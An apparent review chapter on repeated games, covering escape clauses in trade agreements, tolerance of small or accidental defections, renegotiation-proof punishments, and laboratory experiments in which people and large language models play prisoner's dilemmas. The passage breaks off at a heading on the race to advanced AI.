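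Related models suggest that rigid prices can also be best with other kinds of private information. Hanazono and Yang (2007), in *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity*, study firms with private forecasts of demand instead of private costs. They find that rigid prices are best if the forecasts are inaccurate, because firms then lose little by ignoring them. Athey (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, considers costs that persist over time. If a firm's costs never change, sufficiently patient firms again do best with a rigid price, under a similar condition on the distribution of costs. If costs change gradually, the best scheme shifts some production to firms with lower costs.

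Real cartels often behave this way. Athey and colleagues cite a European cartonboard cartel that kept market shares stable and adjusted its price only every six months. They also cite several studies that found more rigid prices in concentrated industries. This evidence is suggestive at best, because firms may also keep prices fixed when changing them is inconvenient.

### How governments have used escape clauses

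Rosendorff and Milner predict that governments will use an escape more often when it carries a smaller penalty. Under GATT, a country that used the official escape clause, Article XIX, had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. A country that accused foreign firms of dumping (selling at unfairly low prices) could impose a duty and owed nothing. Governments invoked Article XIX 150 times from 1950 to 1994, and antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the United States, escape clause petitions never averaged more than eleven a year, while complaints about dumping and foreign subsidies reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

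Article XIX also required stronger proof of injury than the alternatives, so the difference in use doesn't measure the effect of compensation alone. But it fits the broader prediction that governments look for the least burdensome exit.

Rosendorff and Milner use exchange rates to illustrate the danger of setting the penalty for escape too high. Members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism promised to keep their currencies within narrow bands but could negotiate occasional realignments. They became less willing to allow these as they moved towards monetary union, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left the system. The model predicts this pattern when the penalty for escape becomes too high, though one episode is weak evidence.

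Arms control treaties seldom include a clause allowing temporary escape. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, had none. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a country could do damage during a short escape, for instance by testing a weapon, that returning to the treaty would not undo.

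The history of compensation is harder to fit to the theory. In *Seeking Escape* (2009), Krzysztof Pelc found that GATT and WTO members gradually abandoned compensation. When they founded the WTO in 1995, they agreed that a country using the escape clause would generally owe none for the first three years. They also banned voluntary export restraints, under which exporters agreed to sell less abroad and could charge more for the rest. Bagwell and Staiger regard this extra revenue as the closest thing in the system to a cash payment from the importing country to the exporting one. In *Eluding efficiency* (2010), Pelc asks why efficient breach is not more common at the WTO.

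Governments rarely used the escape clause even once they could do so without owing compensation, which suggests that compensation was not the only thing that had kept them honest. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, noted that the clause remained unpopular even though the new rules had made it more attractive. Beshkar and Bond find that governments adopted such protection for only 0.16% of product-country pairs between 1995 and 2010.

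Other burdens may have taken the place of compensation. A government still has to investigate and show serious injury, and other members can challenge its findings before a WTO panel. The 1995 rules also introduced a waiting period, equal to the length of the protection, before a country can use the clause for the same industry again. Antidumping duties remained available as an easier alternative, which could by itself explain why few governments used the escape clause.

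So the WTO's experience is compatible with the claim that an excuse must cost something, but not with the idea that governments pay for the harm they cause. An investigation costs roughly the same whether foreign exporters lose a little or a lot. It can expose a false claim of injury, but unlike a payment equal to the harm, it gives a government no reason to consider whether its own need outweighs the exporters' loss.

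Most of the flexibility in the system requires no excuse. In 2007, WTO members charged less than their cap on 54% of the products that Beshkar and Bond counted, and could have raised those tariffs without asking anyone. These products made up only 22% of imports by value, because large importers tend to have tight caps. A large importer can push down world prices with a tariff, so its tariff increases can do more harm to other countries. The model therefore predicts that it will get a low cap and rely more on the escape clause. In data from 114 countries, governments were less likely to have tariffs below the cap on products for which their country had more market power. They were also several times more likely to use the escape clause for those products, although the probability was still at most about 1%.

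## Ignoring small or accidental defections

Upper cutoffs and escape clauses allow defection when a player has a lot to gain from it. Players may also want a lower cutoff, j, below which defections are too small to be worth punishing. In the all-or-nothing game, the size of a defection is the stake of the round, so a player can defect without punishment whenever the stake is below j.

### When players can see everything

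If players see every move without error, a lower cutoff gains them nothing. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, so if nobody punishes defections below the cutoff j, both players defect there. They lose cooperation in the small rounds, where it is easiest to sustain.

Ignoring small defections can sacrifice little value. If stakes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and the lower cutoff j is 0.5, the players stop cooperating in 39% of rounds but lose only 9% of the total value. The effect on patient players is small. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, the highest upper cutoff they can sustain drops from 9.0 to 8.2. At δ = 0.8 the same lower cutoff has a larger effect, because the players had little more future value than they needed to sustain cooperation. Their highest upper cutoff drops from 3.4 to 2.4, and the value of the relationship drops from 4.3 to 3.0.

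Tolerance also achieves nothing when players can choose how much to cooperate. If they ignore shortfalls of up to 5%, each will deliver 95% of what they promised, the same as if they had promised 5% less and tolerated no shortfall.

A lower cutoff is therefore justified only if enforcement reduces the players' payoffs. Suppose a player can learn what the partner did only through an inspection that reduces each player's payoff by 0.5. With exponential stakes and δ = 0.9, players who inspect every round in which they are supposed to cooperate can't sustain any cooperation, because inspections use up too much of its value. If they skip inspections when the stake is below 0.5, and accept that both will defect in those rounds, they can cooperate at stakes up to 5.2 and the relationship is worth 5.7. But if an inspection reduces each payoff by only 0.1, skipping the rounds with stakes below 0.1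 raises the relationship's value only from 8.97 to 9.02.

Disputes have a similar effect. Two states arguing over whether a fleet landed 100 or 101 tonnes can easily spend more than the extra tonne is worth.

### Mistakes and the grim trigger

Noise is a more common reason for tolerance. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only noisy signals of each other's actions, so an accident or a false report can look like a deliberate defection.

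Suppose every stake is 1, and in each round of cooperation there is a 1% chance that one of the players appears to have defected. Under the strict grim trigger, this ends cooperation after 100 rounds on average. At δ = 0.99, the value of the relationship is

W = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99W, which gives W = 50.3.

Without mistakes, the players' value would be 100, so a 1% error rate cuts it in half. More patient players lose a larger share. The loss is 8% at δ = 0.9 and 91% at δ = 0.999, where most of the payoff they care about comes after the first false alarm.

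A lower cutoff now helps even if monitoring is free. Each attempt to cooperate carries a 1% risk of losing a future worth about 50, an expected loss of about 0.5, so cooperating at stakes smaller than that isn't worth the risk. With exponential stakes and δ = 0.99, a lower cutoff of 0.5 raises the value of the relationship from 50.3 to 56.8.

Shortening the punishment helps far more. When every stake is 1 and g is 1, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, and the relationship is worth 98.1 if the players then go back to cooperating.

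When stakes are random, two lost rounds won't deter a player who stands to gain ten times the usual amount. With exponential stakes, deterring defection at stakes up to 10 takes 12 rounds of punishment. If the players impose all 12 rounds after every apparent defection, the relationship is worth 89.9. If they impose only as many rounds as the stake requires, it is worth 98.4, and ignoring defections helps only at stakes below about 0.01. Ignoring small defections is therefore useful mainly when players can't adjust the punishment to the stake and would otherwise punish those defections too harshly.

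Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion about unforgiving strategies by a different method. They consider a population in which strategies that earn more than average spread, and ask which established strategies can repel an invasion of a given size, whatever mixture of other strategies the invaders use. When players are very patient and mistakes are rare, the grim trigger and all other strategies that never forgive fail this test.

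Win-stay-lose-shift is one strategy that can recover from an accidental defection. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two players use it and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. This single round of punishment is slightly too weak to deter a temptation of 1 in the game above, so the strategy suits games with smaller temptations.

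Limited retaliation also works in some games with a deadline. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies players who can revise their planned actions at random moments but are paid only for the actions in place at the end. After a deviation, both players defect for a fixed fraction of the remaining time, then return to the cooperative plan. This strategy is an equilibrium, and in simulations it is more robust to errors than the grim trigger. However, cooperation under the plan weakens as the deadline approaches, so the result doesn't apply directly to games without a fixed end.

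### Where to draw the line

In the examples above, a false alarm looks exactly like a real defection. Often the evidence comes in degrees instead, and players have to decide how strong it must be before they punish. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) is the classic analysis of this problem. Its firms agree to restrict output but can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm produces too much or when demand is weak.

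The firms agree on a trigger price and keep output low as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all produce the larger, competitive amounts for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding. A firm that secretly produces a little more earns more at once but makes such a price war slightly more likely. The agreement holds if these two effects balance at the agreed output.

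If F is the probability that the price falls below the trigger while everyone complies, and collusion resumes T periods after the low price, then colluding is worth

(gain per period over competition) / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F)

more than permanent competition. With a gain of 1, δ = 0.99, F = 0.01 and T = 3, this gives the 98.1 calculated above for a two-round punishment.

In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, so every firm can work out that a low price reflects only weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because a firm does best to produce the competitive amount while the others are doing so, and because each firm would have a reason to overproduce if low prices were ignored. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars can be a sign of a working cartel, whereas many economists had read them as failed attempts to form one. Ellison's study of the railroad cartel partly supported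 this theory.

The cartel can choose both the trigger and the length of the price war. In normal times, it does best to produce somewhat more than a monopoly would, giving up some profit so that price wars can be rarer and shorter.

It is usually better to combine a less sensitive trigger with a severe punishment than a sensitive trigger with a mild one. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's 1992 explanation that punishing more often and less severely generally wastes value, because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

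To see how much this can matter, suppose an indicator of a player's conduct averages 0 if the player cooperates and 2 if the player defects, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The temptation g is 1, and the players punish whenever the indicator exceeds some threshold.

| Line | False alarms | Defections caught | Punishment needed, in rounds' worth of cooperation | Average cost of false alarms per round |
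|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round in 6 | 84% | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 round in 44 | 50% | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 round in 741 | 16% | 6.4 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 1 round in 32,000 | 2% | 44 | 0.001 |

The most tolerant threshold for punishment reduces the players' payoffs the least, because innocent players very rarely produce evidence bad enough to cross it. However, it catches only one defection in 44 and needs a punishment a little under half as harsh as the grim trigger's at δ = 0.99.

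This advice depends on knowing how errors are distributed. If extreme errors were a hundred times more common than the players assumed, players using the rule in the last row would lose 0.14 per round instead of 0.001. If an accident looks exactly like a deliberate defection, as in the 1% example, moving the punishment threshold doesn't help, and the players do best with the shortest punishment that deters deliberate defection.

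Price wars waste value because all the firms suffer in them. Bagwell and Wolinsky describe a later result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, who showed that very patient players can avoid nearly all of this waste if the public evidence is informative enough about who deviated. The players can then shift future profits from the suspect to the others. Similarly, an escape clause wastes less if the player who uses it pays the partner instead of paying a fine to nobody. Green and Porter's firms can't shift profits this way because they can't tell from a low price which of them might have overproduced.

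### Counting defections

Players can also tolerate a certain number of defections, whatever the size of each. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study this in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each person has a public record of how many times they have defected, which starts at zero. Occasionally, the record counts cooperation as defection by mistake. In this more lenient version of grim trigger, two people cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections and defect otherwise.

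If the limit K is too low, almost all long-lived people will reach it through bad luck, but if it is too high, people with clean records could defect safely until they came close to it.

Even with the best K, the rule works for long-lived people and rare errors only if g < l/(1+l), where l is again the loss from cooperating with a defector. This is because a record shows what its owner did but not why, so someone who defects against a partner in bad standing, as the rule requires, also gets a mark.

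Let m be the share of the population in good standing. A newcomer earns m per round at first, since a share m of partners will cooperate. But averaged over a lifetime, people earn only m², because both partners must be in good standing. Marks account for the difference, m(1−m). A newcomer gets a mark at least as often as they meet someone in bad standing, which happens in a share 1−m of rounds. A first mark therefore reduces a newcomer's total earnings by at most m, and it deters them from cheating only if g is less than m.

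The incentives of people one mark short of the limit set an upper bound on m. When such a person meets someone in bad standing, the rule requires them to defect and lose their own good standing. If they cooperate instead, they lose l once but keep a future worth about m/(1−m). They therefore follow the rule only if l > m/(1−m), or equivalently m < l/(1+l). Since m must also be greater than g, g must be less than l/(1+l).

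With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, up to 71% of people can be in good standing, so both partners cooperate in about half of all meetings. The condition fails for every l once g reaches 1, including at the textbook values g = 1 and l = 0.5. When g is larger than l, no rule based only on people's own past actions can robustly support cooperation. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), by the same three economists, finds that in the harsher versions of the dilemma, any cooperation requires some people to have records at which they cooperate with everyone, even those in bad standing.

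Two permanent partners are in a better position because each knows why the other defected and needn't count a justified punishment against them. But if each may defect three times without punishment and all stakes are equal, they too will use up their allowance immediately. Random stakes give them a reason to save it for large rounds, where it works like an escape clause with a limited number of uses.

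### Many small violations

Any rule that tolerates some defections gives a player an incentive to commit many of them, each just small enough to go unpunished. If a state can exceed its fishing quota by one percent without consequences, it has every reason to do so each year. After ten years it will have taken an extra tenth of a year's quota, without ever exceeding the quota by enough in one year for the other states to punish it.

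The usual way to handle accidental defections is to judge a player's whole record. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considers offences that may be accidents, such as leaving some income off a tax return. Leniency towards honest mistakes encourages deliberate ones, and in a single encounter this is unavoidable. When the situation repeats, the authorities can punish a person whose rate of offences exceeds the expected accident rate by more than a small margin. That margin can shrink as the record gets longer, because a person's actual accident rate tends to get closer to the expected one.

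Suppose honest players defect by accident in 1% of rounds, and a cheat also defects deliberately, for a total rate of 3%. If the players review the record after 100 rounds and punish anyone with more than three defections, they punish 2% of honest players, and 65% of cheats escape. If they wait for 1,000 rounds and punish anyone with more than 20, they punish fewer than one honest player in 500, and only about 3% of cheats escape.

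But delaying a punishment weakens it. At δ = 0.99, a loss 100 rounds away counts for 37% of its full value, and a loss 1,000 rounds away counts for almost nothing. Rubinstein avoided this problem by assuming that people care only about their long-run average, so that no punishment comes too late to matter. With ordinary discounting, a long review helps only if rounds follow each other quickly. Daily emissions readings, unlike annual quotas, can fill a long record within a few years.

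A review period also has weaknesses. A player who has been lucky so far can cheat near the end without reaching the limit, and one who has already exceeded it can keep cheating without further penalty until the next period. A rolling record, in which the oldest rounds drop out one at a time, has no fixed end for players to exploit. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises strategies that respond to the partner's last n moves and can sustain full cooperation, even against a partner with a longer memory.

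When stakes vary, the record should add up the sizes of defections instead of counting them. Otherwise a player can stay within the limit by defecting only in the rounds with the highest stakes, where each defection does the most harm.

### Whether anyone will carry out the punishment

Partners who can renegotiate are tempted to drop a punishment that hurts them both, especially in a market like Green and Porter's, where the firms know that nobody cheated. But if the firms can call off a price war, the threat of one no longer deters them from overproducing.

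The main reply is that players can choose punishments that the punisher wants to carry out. In Farrell and Maskin's punishment for the prisoner's dilemma, the offender cooperates for a while as the partner defects. With g = 1 and l = 0.5, one round of this is enough. The offender gets −0.5 and the partner gets 2, then both cooperate again. A player who defects gains 1 and loses 1.5 in the next round, so defecting isn't worthwhile if δ is at least two thirds. The offender accepts the penalty because refusing it would only postpone it. The partner has no wish to forgive because punishing earns 2 instead of the usual 1.

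Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation when both would prefer another situation in the same equilibrium. They show that in the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can still sustain every outcome they could sustain without this requirement. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved independently that punishments that always profit the punisher can support all these outcomes. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof, but corrected it and confirmed their conditions.

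This kind of penance also reduces payoffs less when there are mistakes. In the example with a 1% error rate and δ = 0.99, the relationship is worth 99.8 to each player on average, compared with 98.1 under two rounds of mutual defection, because most of what the accused player loses goes to the partner. But the evidence has to show who defected, and it should be public because a player who profits from punishing has a reason to make false accusations.

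Some games have fewer punishments of this kind. When two firms compete on price, a punished firm can undercut whatever price its rival charges, so it is hard to hurt one firm while the other still profits. Farrell and Maskin calculate that full collusion here survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profits. If the firms choose quantities instead, a share of just over one ninth is enough.

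Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that even punishments that hurt both sides can survive renegotiation. In their model, one player may propose a new plan after each round, and the other can accept or refuse. Ending a punishment early would benefit both players, but nobody proposes it if their shared convention makes refusing more rewarding than accepting and leaves the proposer worse off than before. Under the paper's conditions, patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than mutual defection does.

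Their example is a bribe, where it seems natural to reward the person who refuses and exposes it. Two partners who are both suffering from a feud seem less likely to treat an offer of peace as a new offence. Penance doesn't need such a convention, because the partner who would have to forgive is better off continuing the punishment.

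## Experiments on lenient punishment and changing stakes

In theory, a strict grim trigger, a more lenient one or a round of penance can each keep two players cooperating. Economists have run laboratory experiments to find out how people respond to a defection and whether they cooperate less when more is at stake.

### Leniency when moves go wrong

The most detailed evidence on leniency comes from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. They had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which errors were introduced deliberately. Each game continued after every round with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. On the scale used here, the temptation g was therefore 2, 1, 0.67 or 0.33, and the loss l equaled g.

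In most groups, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. At this error rate, two people who both try to cooperate will see at least one defection in 23% of rounds. If they used the strict grim trigger, their cooperation would last only about four rounds on average.

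The table covers each person's last four games. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the share of lenient strategies by finding the mix of fixed strategies that best fitted everyone's moves.

| Temptation g | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing | Lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 32% | under 30% | 15% | 18% |
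| 1 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 62% |
| 0.67 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.33 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% |
| 0.33 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 0.33 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% | 40% |

With the same payoffs, people were much more lenient when errors were possible. Many wrote afterwards that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after the first defection. People who gave more to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient, which suggests that people were lenient for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness.

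The strict grim trigger fitted only 3% to 14% of players in the groups with errors. Lenient but unforgiving versions, which wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection and then end cooperation for good, were often more popular. Other players used tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. The estimated share of players using win-stay-lose-shift was zero, although it was an equilibrium in the group with a temptation of 0.33 and an error rate of 1/8.

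Leniency raised earnings when the temptation to defect was low. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn per game against the estimated mix of players. With a temptation of 0.33 and errors of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points, the strict grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. With a temptation of 2, the order reversed, with constant defection earning 3.7 points, the strict grim trigger 3.0 and tit-for-two-tats 1.5.

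Even so, tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any group. A player could have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and then playing leniently. Hardly anyone did this, perhaps because the gain was only 0.2% when the temptation was 0.33 and about 5% when it was 1. Players also had only about eleven games to discover it.

Errors can also make a lenient rule stable. One version of the grim trigger ends cooperation for good only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, a player can safely defect once at the start, but when errors are possible, an accidental defection in the next round would trigger the punishment. At a temptation of 0.33, this risk makes the rule an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%.

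Fudenberg and colleagues also looked for players who cooperate until their partner's share of defections passes some limit, and found no significant number of them. But the games lasted only about eight rounds, so players had little chance to build up the long records that make such a rule accurate.

### Paying the victim back

Tit-for-tat fitted 4% to 19% of the players in the groups with errors, which is odd because it is not an equilibrium in any of them. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with an additional strategy, Payback. Like Farrell and Maskin's penance, it requires the offender to cooperate once while the victim defects, before both cooperate again.

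Payback loses fewer points to errors than tit-for-tat or the strict grim trigger. With a temptation of 0.33 and an error rate of 1/8, two players who both use it can expect 38.8 points each per game, compared with 30.6 under tit-for-tat and 19.6 under the grim trigger. Without errors, all three strategies would yield 48.

Bigoni and colleagues also find that Payback is an equilibrium in every group, including the one with a temptation of 2, where Fudenberg and colleagues had concluded that constant defection was the only equilibrium. A direct calculation narrowly supports Bigoni and colleagues, because a player who tries to defect gains 1.5 points at once and loses about 1.55 later.

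With Payback added to the list of strategies, it fits 7% to 15% of players in the groups with errors, and the share of tit-for-tat falls to zero in most groups. The evidence for Payback over tit-for-tat is weaker than these shares suggest, because either one fits the data about equally well in a shorter list of strategies. Payback also doesn't explain the leniency, since it punishes the first defection. Lenient strategies still account for 51% to 62% of players in the three groups with an error rate of 1/8 and a temptation of 1 or less when Payback is on the list.

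Payback helps explain when people cooperated. Under Andres's stricter condition, cooperating must be worthwhile even if the partner is equally likely to use the same strategy or always defect. Payback meets this condition at a temptation of 1 but not 2, and cooperation rose most between those two values. Tit-for-tat meets it only at 0.67 or below. But there were only four sets of payoffs, so the match could be a coincidence.

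### Playing against a known grim trigger

In these experiments, people had to guess how a partner would respond to a defection. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this uncertainty by having people play a computer that used the strict grim trigger. The researchers explained the strategy, tested people's understanding of it, and displayed the computer's next move before each choice. The temptation was 1, so the best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and in none if it was below.

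In the first part of the study, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, with δ between 0.1 and 0.7. Another 101 students later played longer games, with δ as high as 0.85. In each of the three samples, only 1% to 3% of people always made the best choice, and 3% to 8% did so at least about 95% of the time.

People cooperated more when the future mattered more. Among the first group of students, 10% cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. Estimates from earlier experiments, in which people played each other, imply a rise only from 46% to 56% for inexperienced players. Uncertainty about the partner may therefore explain much of the weak response to δ in ordinary experiments. The incentive constraint predicts a sudden switch at δ = 0.5, but cooperation rose gradually. More than half of the students and online workers in the first part of the study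 cooperated in the first round even at δ = 0.4.

More than half of the people in each sample also cooperated at least once after their own defection had triggered the computer to stop cooperating permanently. This mistake became rarer with practice.

Many people cooperated for several rounds and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end, although the chance of another round never changed. Among the first students, the share of games with such a late defection rose from 10% in the first half of the session to 14% in the second. About three quarters of the students in the longer games defected late at least once.

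One student defected in round six of a game that happened to end there, and gained 45 points. Two games later the same student again defected in round six, but that game lasted 15 rounds. By the end the student had 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

These results count against the strict grim trigger even where the incentive constraint holds. The theory allows for profitable defections and perhaps for accidents, but these people also gambled on defecting when they could expect to lose by it. If two people were using the strict rule, one such defection would end cooperation for good. But people may gamble more freely against a machine than against a person whose trust they would lose.

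### Random losses and larger stakes

The payoffs in those games were certain. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) compared certain payoffs with random ones. In the experiments, 520 people, mostly students, played ten-round games in pairs. In each round a player could cooperate by spending 12 points on protection. If only one player bought protection, both lost 10 points, and if neither bought it, both lost 16.

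In the random versions, if one player did not buy protection, both lost 50 points with probability 0.2, 25 with probability 0.4 or 19 with probability 0.6, depending on the group. The average losses were close to those in the certain version.

Players cooperated in 57% of choices when losses were certain. When losses were random, they cooperated in 31% of choices if they could see what the partner had done, and in 35% if they learned only about losses. The cooperation rate was 26% when losses were rare and large, 31% when they were in between in frequency and size, and 41% when they were frequent and small.

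Only the middle version has exactly the same average payoffs as the game with certain losses, so it gives the cleanest comparison. In that version, players who could see each other's choices cooperated 27% of the time, less than half the rate with certain losses. The higher rate with frequent, small losses may have another cause, because skipping protection there gained a player 0.6 points on average instead of 2.

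Part of the explanation is that people responded to luck. Players who had skipped protection while their partner bought it were less likely to cooperate in the next round if no loss had occurred than if one had. In the theory for games where players learn the stakes after acting, individual outcomes don't have this effect.

The experiment does not directly test that theory, because everyone knew the game would last ten rounds, and backward induction then rules out cooperation with either kind of loss. It also does not show how people behave when they know in advance that a large stake is coming.

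Evidence on stakes that people see in advance comes mostly from single-round games. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) review this evidence in *Homo-silicus* and describe a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues. In it, 162 Japanese students played 30 single-round games with stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen, without learning any results between games. They cooperated less as the stake rose. But stake size made no difference when different people faced different stakes, so people may have been responding to the contrast between rounds.

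Television game shows have given mixed results. List found no important effect of stakes in the American programme *Friend or Foe?*, while two studies of the British programme *Golden Balls* found less cooperation when there was more money to win.

If people cooperate less at high stakes even in a single round, it is probably because they have to give up more to act decently. In a repeated game with random stakes, the same reluctance could lead people to defect at stakes somewhat below the highest level at which future cooperation is worth at least as much as the immediate gain from defecting.

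### Stakes in games between language models

Polachek and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with four large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots: ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.0, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. None reproduced the decline in cooperation. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at the highest stake than at the lowest, while ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected at every stake.

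The order of the games often affected cooperation more than the stakes did. Each prompt contained three games, and all models except DeepSeek-R1 cooperated most in the first and least in the third, whatever the stakes. An experimenter who always presented the stakes in ascending order could easily have mistaken this for the human pattern.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stakes in a repeated game. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages, with every payoff multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. As the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of players that a classifier labelled as always defecting fell from about 39% to 18%. An evolutionary model of the same game predicted that this share would rise to about 97%.

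This result is consistent with the theory of repeated games. If every payoff in every round is ten times as large, the gain from defecting and the later loss both grow tenfold, so the incentive constraint stays the same. The evolutionary model predicts more defection because of how it treats imitation. Members of a population copy those who earn more, and they follow differences in earnings more closely when payoffs are larger. In a ten-round game, this favours constant defection.

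Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models cooperated more because they were trained on human writing and trained to be helpful. But nothing real was at stake for the models, so they may simply have responded to different numbers in the prompt. The results also varied among the three models. GPT-4o's share of constant defection fell from 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large's hardly changed.

Huynh and colleagues then ran 30-round games with three smaller models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, and multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation was highest at multipliers of 1 and 10 and in some cases fell at the largest multipliers. The prompt's language had an effect of similar size. Across all stakes, the small models' share of constant defection was 34% in Arabic and 10% in Vietnamese.

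### How language models punish

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, and repeated each question 50 times. They used the textbook payoffs, with g = 1 and l = 0.5.

GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, which is effectively a grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if the partner had just exploited it, so it punished for one round and then forgave. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a variant of win-stay-lose-shift, and GPT-5's strategy fell between Gemini's and Claude's. Only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, cooperating in 13 of 50 trials after the partner had exploited it. There were no errors in these games. In the experiments without errors that Fudenberg and colleagues used for comparison, people continued to cooperate after 13% to 42%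 of first defections.

Pal and colleagues told models the probability that the game would end after each round and raised it from 1% to 50%, which made future rounds less valuable. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the same strategies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory suggests they should. In games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, although defecting then earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

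Small changes to the prompt could outweigh these effects. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost all the time when one added sentence told them to maximise their own points. How forgiving a model seems may therefore be weak evidence of how it would act for a user who gives it selfish instructions.

### Repetition compared with other ways to secure cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave every model selfish instructions of this kind and compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games.

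Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners but could see a partner's recent record. Under mediation, players could hand their choice to a third party whose rule everyone knew. Under contracts, they could agree on binding payments that depended on what each player did.

In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result of a calculation in which models that earn more become more common.

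| Arrangement | All models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. Compared with that baseline, repetition made a large difference, though less than contracts or mediation in the mixed population. The score for repetition rose to 99% because the models that cooperated poorly dropped out of the calculation, not because any model learned.

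Reputation did worst of the four. With reputation, models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Adding the records of earlier partners, which might help a model recognise a justified punishment, seemed to lower cooperation further, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Repetition could easily support cooperation in all of these games, because the payoffs never changed and future rounds were valuable enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to how well repetition worked. Cooperation would be harder to sustain through repetition in a round with an extreme stake. Contracts and mediation do not depend on future rounds, so they might still work if someone could enforce them. Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

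### Large rounds in an open-ended game

None of these experiments combines a game with no known end and a random stake that players see before they choose. They therefore cannot show whether people do better with a strict grim trigger or an upper cutoff, with or without heavy-tailed stakes. Kunreuther and colleagues left even the simpler case of rare and very high losses to future research.

The two-stake game at δ = 0.9 would make a practical first test. The experimenter could see whether players returned to cooperation in the next ordinary round after both defected at a stake of 20. People in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues played about 90 rounds each, enough for four or five large rounds per person.

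Heavy-tailed stakes would be harder to test. With the exponent of 1.5 used in earlier examples, each person would face roughly one stake above the cutoff in a session. In an experiment of the same size, about three rounds would have a stake more than a hundred times the average, and the experimenter would need to be able to pay for them.

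## Rounds that can end the game: models of the race to advanced AI

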